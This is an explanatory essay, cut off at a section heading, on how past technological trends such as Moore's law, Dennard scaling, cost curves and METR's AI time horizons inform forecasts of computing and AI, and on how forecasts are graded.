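# How past technological success shapes forecasts of computing and AI

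## How forecasts are made from past trends, and how they are graded

Technological forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do and by when. Much of it relies on extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures how fast something has improved and assumes it will keep improving at that rate. Computing is the classic subject. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of components on a chip at a regular interval (about two years since 1975). Engineers call this pattern Moore's law, and people who planned around it did well. Some of them went on to make larger forecasts, about thinking machines or about medicine improving the way chips had.

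If computing kept its promises for decades, how much trust does the next promise deserve? That depends on what the forecaster infers from the record. Three different inferences are common:

- The same trend continues. Chips have become denser for decades, so they will be denser again in two years.
- The pace carries over to another field. Computing power doubled every two years, so some other technology will soon do likewise.
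- More of the input yields a different output. Chips get cheaper and spending on them rises, so machines will become intelligent.

Writers on the future often slide from one of these to another within a paragraph, but each needs its own evidence.

### The same trend continues

A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. If it starts at 1 and doubles every $D$ years, it reaches $2^{t/D}$ after $t$ years. Over 20 years, it grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every two years, but only about 100 if it doubles every three. A one-year error in the doubling time can therefore change a 20-year forecast about tenfold.

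No physical quantity doubles forever. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit, which is very hard to estimate from early data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show why with the most common S-curve, the logistic, which obeys the equation $y' = k(1 - y/L)y$. Here $y$ is the quantity, $k$ its early growth rate and $L$ the limit. While $y$ is a small fraction of $L$, the bracket is very nearly 1, so the equation is close to $y' = ky$, which describes exponential growth. Early measurements therefore determine $k$ but give almost no information about $L$.

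The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every two years.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 16 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
| 28 | 16,384 | 14,078 | 943 |
| 32 | 65,536 | 39,590 | 985 |

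After twelve years the lowest curve is 6% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 20 it is at half the exponential's value and its growth is about to slow permanently. The curve with the higher ceiling shows no usable sign of slowing for the first 24 years. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves, each exactly exponential up to half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements below that point could not reveal where the ceiling is.

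Every trend must bend some day, but Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to unfinished data tend to put the turning point close to the present, whenever the forecast is made. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, adds that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse. World oil production is the standard example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected the global peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives two more examples. The International Energy Agency kept predicting in its yearly outlooks that the growth of solar power would level off, and UN demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to steady.

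The same dispute now surrounds AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's plot of time horizons against release dates rises exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that it had already passed its turning point in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though they acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided because METR fitted its line to the logarithms. They also conceded that data alone could not rule out either shape. Alexander nonetheless puts their curve at the top of his list of S-curves called too early, because the next model released after their analysis departed from it.

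One new data point does not settle the matter, since an S-curve with a later bend would fit again. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to METR's data and found that they described the past about equally well. The steady exponential reached month-long tasks in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating curve reached them in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached them.

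Knowledge of the process behind the trend can break the tie. A long exponential is often a series of S-curves, with each new technology taking over as the previous one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product keeps climbing until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then it flattens. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Anyone who extrapolates such a trend therefore assumes that the next technology will arrive in time to continue it.

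Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for forecasters who know nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this rule of thumb, they should expect the trend to last about as much longer as it has lasted already. In the rule's simplest form, a trend that has held for $a$ years has a chance of $a/(a+T)$ of holding for another $T$. A forty-year-old trend has an 80% chance of lasting ten more years, and AI progress, counted from 2019, has a 22% chance of ending within two. The rule is crude, and its result depends on the starting date chosen, but it gives computing's long record some weight without treating it as a guarantee.

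### The pace carries over to another field

Exponential improvement is common. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 53 technologies and modeled each as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of the cost falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a permanent random shock. They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. Errors grow with the lead time, the number of years between a forecast and its target date, because the shocks accumulate and any error in the estimated yearly rate recurs every year. The model described the spread of these errors well across very different technologies.

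Extrapolating a technology's own trend is safer than borrowing a rate from another technology, because rates differ from one technology to the next. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sorted 97% of US patents into technology domains and estimated how fast each domain improves. The fastest domains were mostly software. The estimates are based on the pattern of links between patents rather than direct measurements of performance, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. Still, a forecaster who expects an arbitrary field to improve as fast as computing is assuming a rate near the top of the range.

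### More of the input yields a different output

Most forecasts of machine intelligence depend on this inference, which is the least supported. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which one applies. Nobody can extrapolate AGI directly, because there is no series of past values to extend. The forecaster has to choose something measurable, such as computing power or a test score, and then add a claim about how much of it amounts to general intelligence. Even a good record for that measure does not support the added claim.

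METR's time horizon is an attempt to get closer to the output, which is hard to do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that Moore's law plots a physical quantity, whereas METR's chart plots a statistical estimate that depends on a model of task difficulty. Reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They argue that equal steps on the chart need not be equal steps in ability, though they do not dispute that the plotted numbers rise exponentially.

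### How to grade a forecast

Grading means judging a past prediction true, false or undecidable against a stated standard. This is only possible if the forecast had precise wording and a date. "Computers will transform medicine" has neither, so it can never be proved false.

Forecasts are also much easier to grade if they include a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(f - x)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

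A large set of forecasts can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

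Grading a forecast requires a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that nothing will change, that the trend will continue at last year's rate, or that such events will happen as often as they have in the past. The last of these requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a new forecast's chance of being right. A lot of disagreement about AI begins with the choice of this class. A forecast of AGI by 2035 belongs both with extrapolations of computing trends, many of which did well, and with confident announcements about thinking machines. No rule determines which class to use, and the two suggest very different odds.

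The last requirement is that predictions be independent. If someone makes twenty unrelated predictions at 70% each, about fourteen should come true, give or take two. If all twenty depend on chips getting cheaper, they will come true or fail together, and a perfect score counts for little more than one correct guess about chips. Many of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for specific dates share that premise. Forecasting methods can also overlap. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that tie a technology's cost to the passage of time with forecasts that tie it to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement should add little confidence.

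### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past long-range forecasts had been. His employer, Open Philanthropy (a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for systematic evaluations of old forecasts, considered grading some himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done a large one. His main finding was that we can learn very little from such evaluations, and he gives seven reasons.

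The first difficulty in grading forecasts is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder, because it is unclear whether a program would count if it aced IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check in practice. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the graders found only two sources, neither with a figure for that year, and had to guess.

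Old forecasters also almost never stated their confidence in numbers. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, they were well calibrated if they had given each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they had given each one 90%. There is usually no baseline for comparison either, so a long list of successes may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.

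His remaining two reasons apply even to well-run exercises. First, few studies used a design, such as random assignment, that would show why one group or method did better than another. Second, it is hard to know whether the old questions resemble the new ones. Tetlock's researchers, for example, chose their questions carefully, while a foundation's staff write theirs quickly, during other work, about events that may have no precedent.

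Enthusiasts and sceptics have therefore mostly argued from anecdotes, which doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. The closest Muehlhauser found to an exception was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists and non-specialists for probabilities about world politics in 1988 and 1997. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The questions were which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and which would see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

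The specialists did well on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. At 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both a forecast of no change and a baseline that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. They did no better than the others on borders (0.097 against 0.092), where errors grew about two and a half times as fast with lead time. The choice of reference class mattered here too. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions came true, or 12%, but the rate was that high only because Tetlock and colleagues had left out countries like Iceland and Fiji. Including them would have lowered the rate and made it easier for everyone to score well.

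These numbers come from only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, who used a scale with no options between 0 and 10%. They are still evidence against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. But they give little reason to expect a good record in one subject to carry over to another, since specialist knowledge improved forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons but not about borders.

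## Moore's law: a trend that held for decades, and where it broke

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore to forecast the next ten years of the chip industry. Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The main customer was the military, since an integrated circuit still cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that other buyers doubted whether anyone could make integrated circuits in quantity. Only 10 to 20% of transistors worked at the time, and these skeptics argued that even at 20%, only about three in a million chips with eight transistors would work.

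Moore wanted to persuade these buyers that integrated circuits would become the cheapest way to buy electronics, and he included the forecast that made him famous as a supporting detail.

### Moore's data and his two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond that number, too many chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

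Moore had very little data. His series began with a single transistor in 1959, continued through a few Fairchild circuits and ended with a chip of about sixty components that was still in the laboratory. Doubling every year from one component gives 64 after six years and 65,536 after sixteen, so Moore was extending a six-year trend by ten years. Under Lindy's law, the trend would have had a 38% chance of lasting those ten years. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he admitted that he'd had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was, and that his argument didn't need it to be precise.

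Moore's forecast was accurate to within a factor of two. He predicted that complexity would double ten times in those ten years, a roughly thousandfold increase, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings.

Other executives had relied more on judgment. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would be making 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. If all three forecasts were right, 3,000 wafers costing $30,000 in total would supply the entire industry's output for a year. Haggerty's number was far too low, but the industry did reach Knowles's.

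Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revisited his forecast ten years later in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The paper broke the growth since 1959 into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings.

| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
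| Less wasted space on the chip | about 100 | 6.7 |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, but engineers had little wasted space left to eliminate. Intel's newest chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which stores data as packets of charge and passes them between tightly packed cells. Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to two years and expected doubling to slow to that rate by the end of the decade.

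Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would start. He knew that Intel had larger CCD memories in development, so he assumed that yearly doubling would continue for about five more years. "I knew too much," he wrote of the episode. Intel then discovered that alpha particles from the chips' packaging could wipe out stored bits, and it never sold another CCD memory after the first. The slowdown began at once. According to Semiconductor Digest, a 64-kilobit memory chip should have appeared in 1976 on the yearly trend, but customers could not buy one until 1979. Assuming five extra years of yearly doubling would have made a forecast for 1980 almost six times too high.

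The two-year rate lasted much longer than the yearly one. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* shows transistor counts doubling at that rate for more than half a century. Brenner, in the *Physics Today* letter *More on Moore's Law*, measured a slightly slower rate for Intel's processors from the early 1970s to the late 1990s, one doubling about every 26 months.

Many writers instead give 18 months, a number that Moore denied ever using. It does fit a different series, the computing capacity of personal computers, which doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009 according to Our World in Data. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months instead of every 26 gives a result about 17 times larger, so forecasters who rely on "Moore's law" have to specify both the quantity and the doubling time.

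### Why processors stopped getting faster

More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster, but until about 2005 they came with extra speed because smaller transistors were also quicker and used less power. The Technium traces the idea that circuits might work better as they shrank to the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who suggested it to a 1960 conference audience that included Moore. In a short passage of his 1965 article, Moore argued that chips with tens of thousands of components would not overheat, because smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit area.

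Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974, and engineers now call the pattern Dennard scaling. A transistor that switches $f$ times a second uses power of about

$$P = CV^2f$$

where $V$ is the voltage and $C$ the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch has to move. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power therefore changes by a factor of

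$$\frac{1}{1.4}\times\frac{1}{1.4^2}\times 1.4=\frac{1}{1.4^2}\approx\frac{1}{2}$$

The transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. The new chip runs them 1.4 times as fast and gives off the same heat as the old one.

All of this depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, which must fall along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. From the early 2000s, manufacturers could lower voltages only slightly. If the voltage stays fixed in the calculation above, each transistor uses as much power as before, but every generation fits twice as many into the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles.

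By the time of Moore's 2006 essay, the insulation inside the transistor was only a couple of molecules thick, and current was also leaking through it. Intel had an experimental material that cut this leak more than a hundredfold, but better insulation did not solve the threshold problem.

Forecasters in 2000 mostly did not expect this. The Pentium 4 was then Intel's newest processor. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had risen almost ninefold over the life of Intel's previous design. *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, from the hardware site AnandTech, concluded that the Pentium 4's design could realistically reach 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years, on a manufacturing process that Intel planned for 2005. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reported Intel's claim that its transistors would by then switch 10 billion times a second.

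Intel never reached half of that with the Pentium 4. It was developing a successor called Tejas to run at higher clock speeds, but TechSpot reports that an early sample was rated at 150 watts at only 2.8 gigahertz, while an existing Pentium 4 needed about 84 watts at that speed. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. Later that year, according to eWeek, it dropped a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and moved engineers to chips with two processor cores.

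A 4-gigahertz chip was physically possible. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* mentions hobbyists who were already running Pentium 4s at 6 gigahertz. But the analyst Dean McCarron estimated that qualifying a 4-gigahertz model for all conditions would cost Intel far more than it could earn from the few thousand it would sell. Heat and power consumption were probably also reasons Intel cancelled the chip. The airspeed record in the previous section ended similarly, when going faster stopped being worth the money.

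Transistor density kept rising throughout. Using Moore's law in 2000 to make forecasts would have worked well for the number of transistors on a chip but badly for clock speed. AnandTech's forecast was wrong even though it extended clock speed's own excellent record, because AnandTech did not ask whether the falling voltages behind that record could continue. Chip makers have since added computing power mainly by putting more cores on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work among them. *Impact of the Digital Revolution on Worldwide Energy Consumption* describes a similar pattern in energy use, in which the energy needed for each function used to fall about as fast as density rose, but physical limits are now slowing that improvement.

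### A forecast that became a plan

Density kept to the trend partly because companies planned for it. In the 1997 interview, Moore called his law "in one respect" a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms knew they had to keep up with the trend to remain competitive, so they spent what it took. He thought the law had especially helped Japanese manufacturers, who knew what to build next once they noticed that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last.

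The Semiconductor Industry Association later wrote the pace into its roadmap, which set a goal of a new manufacturing process every three years, each doubling the density. Moore said that a company that missed a generation was in serious trouble. Finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, so a firm that fitted fewer components onto each acre had higher costs as well as slower products.

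The best evidence that the forecast influenced the outcome is that when companies noticed that new processes arrived every three years, they began introducing them every two years to get ahead of their competitors. If physics alone had determined the pace, noticing it would not have changed it.

A roadmap does not fully explain Moore's law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents the opposing view of Walden Rhines, a chip industry veteran. He argues that Moore's law is one case of a general learning curve, in which people get steadily better at any task they repeat. The cost of an electronic switch was already falling in the days of vacuum tubes, long before anyone had a roadmap. The two explanations are compatible, since learning can explain why costs fall and a shared schedule can explain why so many companies improved at the same regular pace. Planning also has limits,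 as Intel had plans and money for faster clocks but these did not solve the problem of heat.

Staying on schedule also became steadily more expensive. Intel spent about $1.9 billion on research and development in 1996 and $2.5 billion in 1997. Moore remarked in 1997 that jobs engineers had once done "relatively casually" now took teams of people with doctorates. By 2006 the cost of manufacturing equipment was growing exponentially, and capital costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. Anyone who forecasts that density will keep doubling is therefore also predicting that companies will keep paying more for each doubling.

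### Predictions of the end, and the position in 2025 and 2026

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has existed, and Moore himself made some of the mistakes. Around 1959 he concluded that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would yield no working devices, because the crystal quality declined so quickly. By 2006 the industry was using wafers about twelve inches across. In 1975 he made the opposite error, writing that wafers could be expected to keep growing about as fast as chips. A colleague later worked out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000.

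Other supposed limits were financial. Industry insiders once worried that only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory, but by 1997 Intel had factories that cost more than $2.5 billion. According to TechInsights, engineers routinely listed "red brick walls", problems with no known solution, and then solved them. Outsiders who overheard these discussions concluded that innovation in chips was finished, and in the late 1990s the industry struggled to attract talent.

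One reason for these false alarms is that engineers can see only a few chip generations ahead, and people easily mistake the limit of what engineers know how to do for the limit of what is possible. Moore wrote in 2006 that he had always been able to see how to make the next two or three generations, and could now see four. When people asked him when the law would end, as they had at least a hundred times that year, he answered "Not very soon," and added that he could see only about a decade ahead. The next prediction of the law's end could still be right, since transistors are made of atoms and cannot shrink forever.

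More recent opinions differ on whether the law still holds. Tays (2020), in *Are microchips a good metaphor for energy?*, wrote that it had stopped working. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared it dead in September 2022, and Intel's Pat Gelsinger disagreed. Both had a commercial interest, since Nvidia designs chips that other companies make, while Intel was trying to win customers for its factories. In April 2026, doc.surf's stored copy of the Wikipedia article still described the two-year doubling as having held since 1975.

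Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. In 1975, Moore identified larger chips as one of three causes of growth in the number of components on a chip, so that number can keep rising for a while even if density grows more slowly. Cost is a stricter test and closer to Moore's original argument, which was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. The historian Chris Miller regards rising costs as the main threat, and argues in *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?* that they put the computing revolution itself at risk.

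The transistor count's continued doubling every two years in 2026 is therefore compatible with slower gains in price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. Our World in Data's 18-month doubling doesn't show the current rate of those gains, since it measures capacity rather than cost and ends in 2009. A forecaster who needs the price-performance rate for 2025 or 2026 has to measure it for the particular kind of chip.

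### How well trends predict costs in general

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so its success is weak evidence of how often trends last. Estimating that requires a large set of technologies not chosen for their fame. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, chemicals and computer memory. Each series ran for 10 to 39 years. They then tested six proposed formulas by hindcasting, using the data up to each past year to predict later costs.

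One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. In this formula, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total units ever made doubles. Other formulas used annual production or combined several factors.

Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law came close behind. A simple calculation explains why. Let $c$ be the unit cost, and suppose it falls exponentially with time while cumulative production $x$ grows exponentially:

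$$c = Ae^{-at}, \qquad x = Be^{gt}$$

Eliminating $t$ gives a cost proportional to $x^{-a/g}$, which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so both laws fitted the same history. But if Wright's law describes the cause, a government can speed up progress by buying more of a product, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait.

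Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The most elaborate formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Models flexible enough to fit noise typically fail in this way.

Farmer and Lafond used much of the same data to find out how large an error a forecaster should expect. In their random-walk model, if $y_T$ is the logarithm of cost in year $T$, $\mu$ the average yearly change and $n_i$ the random shock in year $i$, then the value $t$ years later is

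$$y_{T+t} = y_T + \mu t + \sum_{i=T+1}^{T+t} n_i$$

The forecaster does not know $\mu$ and estimates it by $\hat\mu$, the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The forecast is $y_T + \hat\mu t$, and subtracting it from the true value gives the error:

$$\text{error} = t(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=T+1}^{T+t} n_i$$

Suppose that the shocks are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $m$ yearly changes then has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Multiplying an error by $t$ multiplies its variance by $t^2$, so the mistake in the trend contributes $\sigma^2t^2/m$. The future shocks contribute $\sigma^2$ for each of $t$ years, or $\sigma^2t$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

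$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future surprises and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The second comes from estimating the trend from limited data. The two are equal at $t = m$, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated trend matters more than future surprises. Moore made such a forecast in 1965, when he used six years of data to predict the next ten.

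In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, a price cut of about 39%, and the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. If a forecaster uses ten yearly changes to predict the cost ten years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is $0.24^2 \times (10 + 10^2/10)$, or 1.15. Its square root is 1.07, and a logarithmic error of that size means the predicted cost is wrong by a factor of $e^{1.07}$, or about 2.9.

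The central forecast is that cost will fall to $e^{-5}$, or 1/148, of its present level. One standard deviation either way gives a range from 1/434 to 1/51, which should contain the true value about two times in three. The table shows how this typical error factor grows with lead time.

| Lead time | 10 yearly changes known | 37 yearly changes known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 1.8 |
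| 10 years | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 6.4 | 3.8 |

A long price record barely improves a forecast for next year, but it makes a forecast for twenty years ahead much more accurate. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern in practice, and their forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the history from 4 yearly changes to 16.

Most of the tests based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Squared errors were about twice as large as the independent-shock model predicted, mainly because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. If the same correction applied to the transistor example, the ten-year range would widen to between about 1/680 and 1/33 of the starting price. That range is very wide, but even its pessimistic end is a price cut of about 97%. It is harder to be confident of a large price cut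 when a technology improves more slowly. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and their corrected ten-year range runs from a price cut of more than 80% to almost no change.

Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts made more than eleven years ahead, although few of the technologies had enough data to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. They started with 66 and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone forecasting today cannot exclude the trends that are about to fail. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data still include several trends that broke, and that the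 breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

The model also sets no upper limit on progress. Given data on clock speeds through the year 2000, it would have rated 10 gigahertz as quite likely, because it doesn't account for heat. It may also miss accelerations. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over very long periods find faster-than-exponential improvement, a claim Ray Kurzweil made central to his forecasts.

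### Smil's objection to borrowing the rate

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that rapid progress in electronics has misled people into expecting hypersonic aircraft, individually tailored cancer cures, printed hearts and a quick end to fossil fuels. Modern life depends mostly on food, energy, materials and transport, which improve much more slowly. The table gives his growth rates and the doubling times they imply.

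| What improved | Period | Yearly rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corn yields | since 1950 | 2% | 35 |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 |
| Light per watt, indoors | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 |
| Energy needed to make steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 (to halve) |

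Passenger travel speed is the fastest-growing entry in Smil's comparison, but it has barely improved since 1958. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the Boeing 707. For chips, Smil uses an 18-month doubling, or continuous growth of 46% a year. This overstates the usual form of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which is 35% a year on the same basis or 41% compounded yearly. The correction barely affects his argument, because the lower rate is still more than ten times most of the others.

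Smil is surely right that nobody should apply the rate of improvement in chips to corn or aircraft. It is less clear that chips caused the inflated expectations. In an earlier essay, *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*, Smil (2008) recalled that promoters of nuclear power in the early 1970s promised that fission would supply all of America's electricity by 2000. The first microprocessors had only just appeared, so Moore's law is unlikely to explain the promoters' overconfidence.

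The best reply to Smil comes from cost data. Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement is common and that information technology stands out for its speed. Smil's examples make progress outside computing look slower than it has to be, because most measure physical efficiency, which has a ceiling. A power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity can never improve more than threefold. Costs have more room to fall, and in Farmer and Lafond's data many chemicals got 5 to 10% cheaper every year, well above the 1.5 to 3% that Smil gives as the usual range.

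Solar power is the most important exception to Smil's argument, because energy is central to it. The inflation-adjusted cost of solar panels fell roughly 2,330-fold, from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond calculated that doubling the efficiency of a coal plant would match only about seven and a half years of progress in solar panels. Smil acknowledges that solar cells have benefited from advances in electronics, but that weakens his division between chips and energy. His warning does apply to the land, installation and storage that a solar electricity system also needs, because their costs fall more slowly.

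He gives no growth rate for medicine, where the data are mixed. DNA sequencing had the fastest-falling cost of all the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, well ahead of transistors. But sequencing is an input to medicine, and making it cheaper does not by itself cure anyone. To forecast cures from sequencing costs, one would have to show how much each extra genome sequenced improves health.

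## Early AI researchers' forecasts, and what a count of later ones found

Moore could extend a short series of measurements. The first AI researchers had no such series, and forecast thinking machines from a handful of programs, each of which did something that most people in the 1950s believed only a mind could do.

### What the first programs could do

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived Logic Theorist in December 1955 and wrote it with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. It proved theorems in propositional calculus, the logic of statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* says it is usually considered the birth of AI. Finding a proof means choosing among a huge number of possible steps, so Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but are not guaranteed to work. The team's next program, General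 Problem Solver, compared its current position with its goal, looked for a step that would reduce the difference, and set smaller goals along the way. According to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, the two programs seemed to confirm the old belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose the best available move. It also stored earlier results and learned from them. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, rated the program as equal to a good county player and far better than Samuel himself. Its ability to outplay Samuel helped discredit the idea that a programmer only gets out what he puts in.

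In the 1960s, Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems posed in English. Terry Winograd's program held conversations about a simulated table of toy blocks, using an internal model of where each block was. Both programs depended on a very narrow subject matter, and Winograd knew how much lay outside it. In one of his examples, councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared violence" is changed to "advocated revolution", "they" means the women. Working out which group is meant requires a good deal of knowledge about politics.

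### What Simon, Newell and Minsky predicted

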